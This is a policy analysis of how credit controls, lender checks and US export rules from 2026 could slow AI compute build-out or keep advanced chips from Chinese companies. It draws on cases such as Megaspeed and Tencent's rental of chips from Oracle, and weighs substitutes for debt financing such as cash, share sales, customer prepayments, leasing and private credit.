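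Yu overstates his case in saying that legal permission is almost never the critical bottleneck. When the United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in 2025, better loan terms would not have made the sales legal. Yu points out that sovereign funds can wait longer for a return than private investors and can pursue political aims. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, closed a $49 billion fund in July 2026. American limits on private lenders could therefore give such funds more influence over who gets compute.

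### Proposals to slow AI

In a December 2025 video, Senator Bernie Sanders said that AI was moving too quickly and called for a national moratorium on new data centres. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later introduced a bill to impose one. Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers* reports that the sponsors present it as a way to give regulation time to catch up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Wants To Pause New Data Centers* (2025) objects that he would be stopping investment precisely because he expects it to succeed. The same objection would apply equally to a credit control intended to slow AI.

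A moratorium would stop Microsoft from building data centres with its own cash, which a deposit rule couldn't do. But it wouldn't stop anyone from putting new chips into existing data centres, whereas a deposit rule would make those chips harder to buy on credit.

There seems to be no prominent proposal to use credit controls to slow AI, although there may be a less visible one. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but the new majority can't introduce bills until the new Congress meets in January 2027. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and would be the obvious choice to lead it. This improves the prospects of her transparency bill more than those of a lending limit, since she hasn't proposed one in her letter or her bill.

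### Objections to using financial powers

The legal objection is strong if a government uses powers meant for something else to slow AI. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A regulator that held back hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by calling GPU loans unsafe would be easy to challenge in court.

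*The Federal Reserve's Forgotten Credit Mandate* argues that the Federal Reserve's real task under its governing law is to regulate credit, and that it can act against excessive lending even without general inflation. But the paper also argues that the Federal Reserve should use only the tools Congress has given it and leave problems that lending didn't cause to others. On that view, it could respond to a dangerous boom in AI debt, but not to dangerous AI that companies had financed soundly.

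It would be better for Congress to pass a new law. Congress gave the government clear powers over credit in 1950 and 1969, and courts would be much less likely to object to a new Act that named AI chips and stated its purpose.

Financial regulators may also lack the competence to run such a rule. Fortune's *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026) argues that the Federal Reserve's usual models focus on inflation and employment and give financial conditions little independent weight. Bank examiners also have no special knowledge of which AI systems are dangerous, but they wouldn't necessarily need it. Another agency could decide which chips and buyers the rule covered, and the financial regulator would only check deposits and repayment periods. The Fed's lack of information about who is financing AI is a more serious problem, but regulators could collect that data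 by requiring every lender to register, as Regulation W did.

Officials could also use bank supervision to punish companies they dislike. In 2013, the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for payday lenders and other businesses. Critics said the department pressed banks to drop lawful customers. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA, a gun-rights group, could pursue its claim that a New York regulator had coerced financial companies into cutting ties with the group because of its views. An AI developer that lost its loans after criticising the government could bring a similar case.

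Publishing the rule, applying it to all loans of the same kind and letting companies appeal would reduce this danger. The danger would be harder to avoid with a rule for named buyers, since officials would have to choose the names. But a long public consultation would give neoclouds months to borrow before the rule began. The Federal Reserve Board gave car buyers only a weekend's notice in October 1950, and a new law would have to allow similar speed to prevent a rush.

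## Enforcement through lenders and chip sellers

To enforce a rule on chip credit, officials have to find out who bought the chips, who paid for them and who uses them. A financed purchase leaves more evidence than a cash purchase, because lenders ask for documents before they pay and usually keep checking until the borrower repays them. But each company holds only part of the evidence, and the companies are often in different countries.

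### The records of a financed purchase

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud borrows $400 million to buy servers for one large customer, and the lender pays out the loan in eight stages of $50 million. The seller's invoices list the machines, each with a serial number. The loan agreement identifies the customer whose rent will repay the debt. The lender registers its claim on the servers so that other creditors know the neocloud has already pledged them. The lender will normally want the servers insured too, so the insurer learns where they are.

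| Record | What it can show | Who usually sees it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's invoice | Buyer, price and number of machines | Seller, buyer and lender | The user, and any later resale |
| Loan agreement | Customer contract, site and permitted uses | Borrower and lenders | Users behind the named customer |
| Registered claim | Who pledged equipment to whom | In many countries, anyone who searches the register | Equipment that nobody has pledged |
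| Insurance policy | Declared location and value | Insurer, owner and lender | Remote users |
| Serial number | Maker and model of one machine | Maker, owner and anyone who inspects it | Where the machine is now |
| Payments | Who paid whom, and when | The banks that handled them | What the money bought |

An inspector finds a violation by comparing these records. If the invoices list 200 servers and the lender's engineer counts 150 at the site, the neocloud has to account for 50 serial numbers. A lender that discovers this after the third stage can withhold the remaining $250 million, which stops five-eighths of the order. The servers it has already paid for could still be used unless the lender declared a default and seized them, or the government acted against the operator.

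When a buyer pays cash, there is no loan agreement, no registered claim on the chips and no lender to send an engineer to inspect them. The sale still leaves an invoice and a payment record, but the bank that transfers the money doesn't see the chips' serial numbers.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability* describes a deal in which a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) buys chips and leases them to xAI. The chip invoice would name the SPV, and only the lease would name xAI. The lenders read the lease because its rent repays them, so the SPV hides the user from outsiders more than from its lenders. In deals like this, a government that collected only invoices would learn the names of the SPVs, which have no business of their own, but not who uses the chips.

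### A rack traced through a Shanghai loan

In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters used a loan filing to trace a restricted server rack, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* explains. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack of 72 GB300 chips to Shanghai Innovation Bank for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The reporters entered the rack's serial number from the filing into a public warranty database, which identified the model and its maker, Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan.

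Shipping such a rack to China requires a US licence, and it is unclear whether anyone had one. Gigabyte wouldn't tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. Shalev (2026) reports in *The Trail of Nvidia's Blackwell Chips* that Gigabyte later said it had shipped the rack to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, but still didn't name the customer. Gigabyte's own invoice would identify the customer, but finding out who moved the rack from Malaysia to Shanghai would take shipping and resale records from other companies.

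The loan was about two and a half times Wing's estimate of $5.68 million for a 72-GPU rack. Either the bank took other security as well, or the rack cost far more in China than elsewhere.

Other Chinese loan records are less precise. Outlook India's *Alice Huang Firms Listed $270M AI Servers In China* reports that Reuters found entries in a Chinese central-bank registry for up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million. Companies linked to Alice Huang, the former head of the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed, had raised money against them. The entries don't establish which chips the machines contained or how they reached China. Creditors use such a registry to avoid lending against machines that are already pledged, so they need little technical detail. To use one for export enforcement, a government would have to require a chip model and serial number in every entry. That would add little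 work where lenders already collect them, but Beijing has no reason to help enforce American rules.

### Chip makers, lenders and data-centre operators

Three kinds of company could enforce a rule on the government's behalf.

| | Chip makers | Lenders | Data-centre operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A handful, with Nvidia far ahead | Many banks and funds, though a few arrange the largest loans | Many, in many countries |
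| Knowledge | First buyer, model and serial number | Customer contracts, ownership and payments | Who rents the machines and how many |
| Incentive | To sell more chips | To get repaid | To keep tenants |
| Exposure to US penalties | Direct, as exporters | Mainly if they know of a violation | Direct since November 2026, but harder to enforce abroad |

Chip makers are the easiest to supervise, and they can stop a delivery before it happens. But much of their hardware passes through server builders, so they may not deal with the final buyer. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded some of its largest orders with Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to China's Inspur, which the United States blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia now says it is completing its checks on Aivres and doesn't plan to sell to it (AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit,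 Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). Those checks would have been more useful before Megaspeed placed its orders. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to prefer loose rules, and The Tech Portal reports that it lobbied against limits on remote access.

Lenders look further ahead than sellers because they need the customer to keep paying for years. But a Chinese company that pays its rent on time is a good customer, even if its use of the chips breaks US law. The violation matters to the lender only if it could interrupt the rent or bring a penalty. A lender with no American business has less to fear from penalties or bad publicity.

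Operators know the most about who uses the chips, though how much they know depends on what they operate. A landlord that rents out space and power may know only the neocloud that installed the servers. The neocloud assigns machines to accounts, but it may not know who uses the computing time that a customer resells. Operators also stand to lose the most by reporting what they know. Analysts link 30–45% of Malaysia's data-centre capacity to Chinese demand, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*.

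Lenders are most useful as a check on chip sellers and operators. A bank could withhold each installment of a loan until the serial numbers on the seller's invoice matched the machines at the site and the operator had named the machines' users. If the borrower was paying on time, the bank would need a legal duty to do this.

### The American measures of May and November 2026

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company itself is outside China. Commerce's export-control bureau restated this requirement on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, for example, couldn't buy restricted chips for a Malaysian data centre unless the exporter had a licence. The guidance let legitimate data-centre operators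 keep using chips they already had.

Many companies treated it as legal for a Singapore neocloud with no Chinese parent to buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba. ByteDance rents computing power from DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, two of the region's largest data-centre borrowers. Data-centre companies based in Asia-Pacific have raised about $49 billion in loans since 2023, often secured on customers' contracts, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*.

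On 16 November 2026, the bureau released an interim rule on renting. It took effect three days later, but the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The National Law Review (2026) describes two main controls.

Under the first, suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. Suppliers don't need a licence if the recipient has American headquarters or an American parent, but they must report each transaction to the bureau the following month, including the parties, their parents, the product and the quantity. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates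 also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for pre-approved companies.

The second control applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China, Macau or 23 other countries under US arms embargoes access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is about 750 H100s.

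That limit is low in dollar terms. Megaspeed's records list 2,248 servers with H200 chips, which have the same score, for $547 million, or about $243,000 each. If each server holds the usual eight GPUs, 95 servers costing about $23 million would exceed the limit. Almost any loan large enough to interest an international bank could therefore finance a data centre that needs a licence.

Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's machines between connected sites. The limit also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and customers elsewhere that train AI models for those companies. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators might stay under the limit with each one, and no single lender or operator would see the total.

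### Customer checks and the 90-day period

Suppliers must now obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, the bureau will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The data centre's operator can still lie, as borrowers can on the purpose statements for share loans.

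The rule also covers chips that left the supplier long ago. If a data centre in Malaysia replaces a local customer with a large Chinese one, the change counts as a transfer that needs permission, even though no hardware moves. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence to continue.

The rule exempts any amount of computing power that a Chinese company uses exclusively to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports it to the bureau. ByteDance could use the same GPUs to choose videos for TikTok users or to train a language model, and only the training would count toward the limit. A lender can't tell from the rent which of these the GPUs are used for. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption by saying that such companies will need a licence after 90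 days.

The legal basis is also open to challenge. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the bureau appears to be claiming this authority in the new rule without such a law. An operator that lost a valuable Chinese tenant would have good reason to sue.

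### What lenders must do and what they choose to do

WilmerHale describes duties for companies that supply the hardware or hold it after export, and a bank that only lends money does neither. The bank could still violate General Prohibition Ten by financing chips when it knew of an export violation, but that prohibition is much narrower than a duty to investigate every customer.

Finance vehicles that own chips and lease them out are more exposed, because the owner may have to seek permission for a new use. An ordinary lender could also face the rule after a default. If it seized servers in Malaysia and sold them there, the sale would probably need a licence unless the buyer was American. With fewer possible buyers, the servers are worth less as security. 9fin describes an earlier version of this problem in a planned loan of $3–4 billion for GPUs in Indonesia, where some of the users were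 Chinese companies that faced legal limits on owning the collateral.

Katten recommends that lenders check export compliance before lending, require promises about it from the borrower and treat a breach as a default. This advice protects the lender's money, and lenders had begun to follow similar advice before the rule. GMI Cloud's proposed loan would require it to repay everything early if the United States put its customer, Tencent, on a list of restricted companies. Such a clause protects the lender from losing the rent, but it wouldn't stop Tencent from using the chips before a listing, and a violation that never led to a listing wouldn't trigger it.

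### The loans that lenders paused

Within about two weeks of the announcement, lenders had slowed or declined several loans for data centres with Chinese customers, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*.

| Borrower | Proposed loan | Chinese customer | Lenders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some delayed while they made more checks |
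| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks reassessed the loan |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined and others asked more questions |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

Bridge accounts for 85% of the roughly $7.8 billion total, so the final effect depends mostly on what its lenders decide. None of the four loans had clearly collapsed. More than a dozen bankers said uncertainty about the rule would "at the very least" delay deals, which leaves cancellation possible. Ben Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer, was more confident, saying the curbs would slow the market but not stop it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, likewise expects them to "slow the boom more than derail it" for well-positioned banks, according to The Business Times' *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing*.

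Banks also started reviewing loans they had already made. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks asked data-centre clients to identify the users of their chips and prove that they were following the new rules, according to NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*. Standard Chartered and banks operating in Singapore kept Singapore's financial regulator informed. OCBC, one of the three Singapore banks, expects no serious problems because most of its data-centre lending is for American hyperscalers. Data centres make up only about 3–5% of the three banks' loans, so waiting a few months costs them little.

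This enforcement comes more from caution than from legal duty. In January 2026, Chinese companies could still legally rent advanced chips abroad, but at least nine bankers were worried about American scrutiny of such deals, according to The Business Times' *Asia bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips, China*. A Western bank had turned down a Malaysian data-centre operator because of a link to China.

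Another case in the same article shows that a borrower whose financing is delayed may still get a loan. PaleBlueDot AI, an American neocloud, wanted about $300 million for Nvidia chips in Tokyo that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu would use. JPMorgan bankers had worked on the deal for months without much progress. By November, PaleBlueDot had a $255 million loan for a Japanese data centre serving Xiaohongshu, and one of the lenders was asking lawyers whether the new rule could force early repayment. Japan isn't one of the five countries, but the worldwide limit could still apply, since $255 million buys far more than 750 H100s' worth of computing power.

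### Why a few weeks' delay proves little about compute

A late loan delays a data centre only if money is the last thing missing. If the servers are due in June, approving the loan in February instead of December needn't delay them.

The rule also restricted the chips themselves, so the lenders' response is hard to measure separately. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), which retells other outlets' reports, says Nvidia told manufacturing partners in late November to halt server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. If so, even a fully funded neocloud would have been waiting for hardware.

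Existing machines could keep running for Chinese customers during the 90 days. Some Chinese AI companies had tried to reserve capacity abroad before the rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal. Freedom Bunker reports that Asian data centres were trying to rent spare capacity to American buyers. These rentals would take computing power away from Chinese companies without reducing the world's total.

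Better evidence will come in 2027, when it becomes clear whether Bridge gets its loan, how many licences the bureau grants and how much capacity Chinese companies still rent in the region.

### Who paid for Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and ran data centres in Malaysia. The US government suspects some of the chips may have gone to China illegally. On 23 November 2026 it blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged the GB300 rack, has acknowledged providing services to Megaspeed, but there is no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent the rack to Shanghai, according to Indulgexpress' *Nvidia's Blackwell chips surface in China*.

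Much of Megaspeed's money seems to have come from its customer, Apex. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises a Reuters review of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals total $13.3 billion, but that figure counts some transactions more than once and includes deposits and loans. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, though AsiaOne describes the second as an order, not a deposit. Both work out at about $3.45 million per unit.

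In July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order for 249 GB300 modules at $804 million, plus $136 million of components, or about $3.8 million per module in total. If Apex's deposits were for similar systems, they would have covered about 90% of the hardware's price, leaving little for a bank to finance. But the records don't link the deposits to particular purchases, and Reuters couldn't establish which transactions went ahead.

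Apex also had a lender's rights, because Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment to it as collateral in June 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). The pledge was still active in November 2026. Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet against Nvidia's shares, alleged in May that Alibaba may have sent billions through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper had a reason to exaggerate, but the pledge and the deposits are consistent with its claim.

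In 2025 JPMorgan and Citigroup each committed about $120 million to a $2.8 billion loan for a Bridge data centre in Malaysia that had service contracts with Megaspeed. Megaspeed's records include a lease from the Malaysian company YTL that required a $300 million bank guarantee, though it is unclear whether any bank provided one.

### What the lenders could have known

A bank that searched Malaysian company records after June 2024 could have found Speedmatrix's pledge to Apex, and Singapore's records would have shown that Alibaba owned Apex. Visits to the companies' offices might have raised further doubts. The Straits Times visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in October 2025 and saw no sign of activity, and a neighbouring tenant said the office had always been empty. In November 2026, the newspaper found what seemed to be an interior design firm at the registered address of Megaspeed's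 owner, Swiftdata.

These facts would have justified more questions but wouldn't have proved a violation. Knowing that Alibaba rented Megaspeed's chips would probably have reassured a bank in 2025, because Alibaba could afford the rent and companies widely regarded the arrangement as legal.

The bureau now disputes that view. In the November rule, it says the 2023 requirement always covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, and data centres where such a company uses more than half the computing power. On that reading, a customer that paid for most of the hardware and held a claim on it could have been the real buyer. But a bank's lawyers could reasonably have relied on the bureau's earlier advice that renting out computing power wasn't an export.

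Even a careful bank probably couldn't have discovered whether chips had moved to China. The internal records Reuters saw don't identify the final users or show hardware reaching China. Only a count of the machines could show whether any are missing. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to lead a count and independently check its compliance. The count will be convincing only if the firm compares serial numbers at each site with the sellers' invoices.

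A control that covered only bank loans would have missed Apex's deposits. To cover them, a control would have to treat large customer prepayments as credit and require neoclouds to report who made them. Under such a control, Megaspeed would have had to disclose Apex's $2.12 billion deposit in March 2025, about 20 months before the United States blacklisted either company.

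## What buyers would do instead

Apex's deposits are an example of substitution, which is any way of obtaining compute without the restricted credit. If a government barred new debt for a year, borrowers other than the hyperscalers would lose up to about $227 billion in financing, according to a rough estimate based on figures from Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. To fill much of that gap, a substitute would have to supply tens of billions of dollars to the companies that could no longer borrow.

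### Cash and new shares

The easiest substitute for financing is the buyer's own cash. No limit on loans or guarantees affects a buyer who pays with it, and a cash-in-advance rule only makes a buyer with enough cash pay sooner. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle took in $542.9 billion from their operations, which covered about 97% of their $556.9 billion of capital spending (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*).

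The combined figure makes the companies' finances look stronger than they are, because Amazon can't spend Microsoft's surplus. The five companies also paid shareholders $50.6 billion in dividends and buybacks, so they needed about $65 billion from reserves, borrowing and share sales. If they had paid shareholders nothing, they would have needed only $14 billion. They have already cut buybacks 83% from a year earlier. No payment term would stop a company from spending its own cash on chips. To prevent that, a government would have to cap or license the purchases.

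Companies can also sell new shares. A deposit rule encourages this because money from shareholders counts as the buyer's own. Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that Meta announced a plan in October to raise $97.5 billion this way, and that Alphabet increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion in June.

Little of the money Meta plans to raise by selling stock will arrive in 2026. Gradual sales of $60 billion in shares won't start until 2027. Meta may not receive the cash for another $25 billion of ordinary shares until November 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Launches $35B Stock Offering, Plans Another $60B Program In 2027* (2026). The remaining stock, about $12.5 billion of preferred shares, is the most likely to bring in cash this year.

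Selling shares is hardest for the companies that most need a replacement for debt. CoreWeave's share price fell about 35% between the start of the year and 5 November, according to SGGP. After a fall of that size, a company must issue 54% more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the business. A government could stop chip makers from buying their customers' shares (Nvidia is buying $3 billion of Meta's), but it would be much harder to justify stopping ordinary investors.

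### Customers who pay early

Customer prepayments have become a large source of money for some neoclouds. Nebius expects $10 billion in prepayments in 2026, or 37% of its planned $27 billion of capital spending, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). On qualifying contracts it signed in the third quarter, prepayments more than covered the related capital spending, up from 50–60% in the second quarter.

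Nebius made this change in the same quarter that its bond sale failed, so upfront payments from customers may have replaced money it had hoped to raise from bondholders. But demand was also strong. Nebius estimates that comparable new contracts would earn back their cost in 19 months, down from 22, and a seller in that position can ask for more money upfront whether or not it needs it.

Oracle received $11.4 billion of prepayments between June and August that "included a significant financing component", according to its quarterly filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. In accounting, this means the customer paid so far ahead that part of the payment works like a loan to the seller.

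Prepayment can be cheaper than the debt it replaces. Suppose a customer pays $1 billion upfront for a year of computing that the neocloud delivers evenly over the year. On average, the customer is lending the neocloud $500 million. If the customer can borrow at 5%, this costs it $25 million. If the neocloud had to borrow the same amount at 15%, it would pay $75 million. The customer could ask for a $50 million discount and leave the neocloud no worse off. However, the customer would lose money if the neocloud failed before delivering.

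A rule that counted prepayments as credit would need a minimum payment size, or it would also cover small customers who pay upfront for a year of cloud service to get a discount.

Even Nebius could not rely on prepayments alone. It plans to spend $40–45 billion in 2027 and expects $17–20 billion in prepayments. Its own cash and loans backed by contracts would bring the total to 75–85% of its spending, leaving roughly $6–11 billion to raise elsewhere.

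### A customer that buys the chips itself

A customer with enough money can also buy the chips and pay the cloud company only to run them. Nellis reports in *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings* that Oracle said in September its customers were increasingly paying for chips. Oracle signed $67 billion of AI contracts between March and May, and in most of them the customer either prepaid or supplied its own hardware.

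Suppose a neocloud plans to buy $1 billion of GPU servers with $200 million of its own money and an $800 million loan. A hyperscaler has agreed to rent all the servers and supply the computing power to an AI developer. In 2025 the Japanese data-centre operator Datasection bought servers containing 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips for $272 million. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 18,400 chips.

A new rule then blocks the loan. The hyperscaler buys the same servers from the same seller, with cash it had set aside for share buybacks, and puts them in the building the neocloud had prepared. The developer gets its 18,400 chips on the original date, and total compute is unchanged. The neocloud still earns rent on the building, but the hyperscaler now keeps the profit on the chips.

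This example is realistic for Microsoft, which spent $4.4 billion on buybacks in the third quarter, enough to pay for four such orders. Total compute could even rise, because the neocloud still has its $200 million and could spend it on about 3,700 other chips.

Now suppose the hyperscaler has no spare cash because it has committed its whole budget to chips, including $1 billion of servers for its own use. It can still supply the developer, but only by cancelling its own order.

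| GPUs bought | No rule | Rule; hyperscaler has spare cash | Rule; hyperscaler has no spare cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the neocloud, for the developer | 18,400 | 0 | 0 |
| By the hyperscaler, for the developer | 0 | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| By the hyperscaler, for itself | 18,400 | 18,400 | 0 |
| Total | 36,800 | 36,800 | 18,400 |

If the hyperscaler could find $400 million of spare cash, it would have to cancel only $600 million of its own order, and the total would fall by about 11,000 chips. In either case, the total would fall only if nobody else bought the cancelled servers. When chips are scarce, another cash-rich company would probably buy them.

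Amazon is closer than Microsoft to the second case. It pays no dividend and hasn't bought back shares since 2022, so it has no payouts to cut. In the third quarter it raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt. If a rule limited only loans secured on GPUs, Amazon could still sell ordinary bonds and buy the neocloud's servers with the proceeds. To reduce the total, the rule would have to cover hyperscalers' bonds too, or limit how many chips each company could buy.

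### Renting

A company can rent chips to avoid a rule on its own financing, but someone still has to buy them. In October, SpaceX said that an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo would buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, with principal payments of about $40 billion. This is probably the $40 billion of debt that Musk said SpaceX had secured for Nvidia GPUs. A limit on SpaceX's own borrowing might not cover the lease.

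A minimum deposit on chip purchases would also restrict leasing, because the leasing company has to buy the chips first. If Apollo's affiliate had to put down 50% on $40 billion of hardware, it would need $20 billion from its investors before it could lease anything to SpaceX. A government that wanted to slow the whole build-out could therefore apply the deposit to whoever buys the chips and largely ignore the lease.

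Renting is a more serious problem for a government that wants to deny compute to a particular company. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent had agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle in South-East Asia for five years. The deal is worth about $7 billion, and Tencent would pay roughly 30% of that, or about $2.1 billion, upfront. Buying servers with 100,000 B200s would cost $5.44 billion, Tom's Hardware estimates. But neither company has said which chips Tencent is renting, and the price of about $1.60 per chip-hour looks more like the price of an older model, which might cost less to buy.

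Commerce's November rule would probably require a licence for a rental of this size. A law could give that requirement a more secure legal basis. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed. The bill would treat remote access to chips as an export, including access to chips inside the United States. Supporters say it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip while letting the same customer use it over the internet.

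Opponents answer that strict customer checks could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, and that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths. American intelligence agencies might also learn less about Chinese AI developers if those developers stopped using American clouds. Outsiders can't easily judge how much intelligence would be lost. Tan also says that China has few AI chips to spare for export, so the risk of a move to Chinese chips looks limited for now.

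### Private credit, insurers and foreign banks

Private credit gets around limits on banks, much as finance companies and offshore offices did under earlier controls. The funds seem to have money available. Direct-lending funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank, raised about $129 billion between January and September 2026, 35% more than in the same months of 2025, according to KSL. Their lending fell 28% in the third quarter, to $49.77 billion.

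At that rate they would lend about $200 billion a year to companies of every kind, so they couldn't fill the $227 billion gap even if they lent only to AI companies. Other private lenders, such as insurers, could add to this. The asset manager Carlyle estimates that private credit could be called on to finance about $1 trillion of AI compute. That is more than half of the assets the industry now manages, which must therefore total less than $2 trillion. If each fund limited AI to a fifth of its assets, as a cautious manager might, the industry would hold less than $400 billion in AI investments. Carlyle recommends that lenders set such limits before the build-out speeds up further.

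A bank can also keep lending by paying an insurer to take part of the risk. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* says that a typical deal covers 20–50% of a loan and costs 50–70% of what the bank expects to earn on the insured part. A bank that expects to earn $20 million a year on a loan and insures 40% of it would pay $4–5.6 million and keep at least $14.4 million. Unless the ceiling counts insured loans in full, this gives the bank room to make another loan at a modest price.

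Buyers could borrow from foreign banks where a domestic rule doesn't apply. Société Générale provided €7.2 billion ($7.87 billion) of data-centre finance in 2026, up from €5.2 billion in 2025, and sold more than half of it to investors, according to Reuters' *SocGen prepares for slowdown in AI-driven data centre financing*. But by December it was declining some deals and planned to be stricter about new ones. SGGP reports that the Japanese banks MUFG and Sumitomo Mitsui had also become more cautious, and that Korean banks still found it hard to value GPUs as collateral.

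These foreign banks would have been a weaker substitute in late 2026 than a year earlier, but they might return if an American rule left good borrowers without a lender. For example, if the rule raised the interest rate for a neocloud with a hyperscaler contract from 6.5% to 9%, a foreign bank that made the loan would earn an extra $25 million a year on each $1 billion.

### Sovereign funds and state credit

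A sovereign fund can supply the deposit as well as the loan. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, raised a $49 billion fund, exceeding its $45 billion target, according to Yu. If it put $10 billion of that into a company buying chips, that would cover a 50% deposit on $20 billion of hardware. In practice, a fund invests over several years and doesn't put everything into new chips. A few weeks after closing the fund, MGX joined other investors in buying Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion. Buying an existing company adds no compute unless the new owners expand it.

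The buyer may have to make political concessions, since MGX may want a data centre in Abu Dhabi or a say in who uses the chips. The United States could ask the Emirati government to apply its deposit rule to funds like MGX, and it has some leverage because Emirati companies need American permission to buy chips.

State credit is harder to measure. SGGP reports that China's central bank is encouraging banks to lend more to AI, software and service companies that have little collateral, but the report is second-hand and gives no amount. Such lending would get around a foreign limit on Chinese companies' debt, and the Chinese banks or the state would bear any losses. Because a US rule on lending couldn't stop this, the United States would have to either refuse to sell the chips or require buyers to pay with their own money and prove it.

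### Crypto-based lending

A few lenders raise money by issuing digital tokens. Savers buy a token designed to stay worth one dollar, and can exchange it for another that earns interest. The lender uses the savers' money to make loans secured on GPUs, and pays the savers from the interest on those loans. Borrowing this way could get around a rule that applied only to banks and registered funds.

One lender of this kind advertises three-year loans at 7–10% interest for borrowers with an investment-grade customer and up to 15% for those without a long contract. It also charges a 3% fee and requires a 20–30% deposit. It says it has signed more than $1.2 billion of GPU-backed loan facilities in total, about 0.2% of the AI-related debt that Bank of America's figures imply for 2026.

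These loans pay for servers that a normal manufacturer delivers to a known site. If the seller had to verify the deposit before shipping, using tokens wouldn't help the buyer. The amounts lent are currently too small to make this a priority, though strict controls on other lenders would encourage more of this lending.

### Chips from other makers

A rule that applied only to Nvidia would send some buyers to its competitors. Nellis reports that Oracle is adding Google's TPUs and chips from Cerebras and SambaNova to its cloud. All three makers are American, so an American rule could cover them by setting a performance threshold instead of naming a company or type of chip.

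Chinese chips are outside American control once a Chinese factory has made them. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimated that Huawei would likely make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. At $27,000 each, those would be worth about $10.5 billion. Huawei's best available chip early in the year had about 60% of the performance of an H100, so buyers who switched to it would need more chips and more power for the same work. Payment rules would not reduce Huawei's output, though limits on the machines and parts it needs might.

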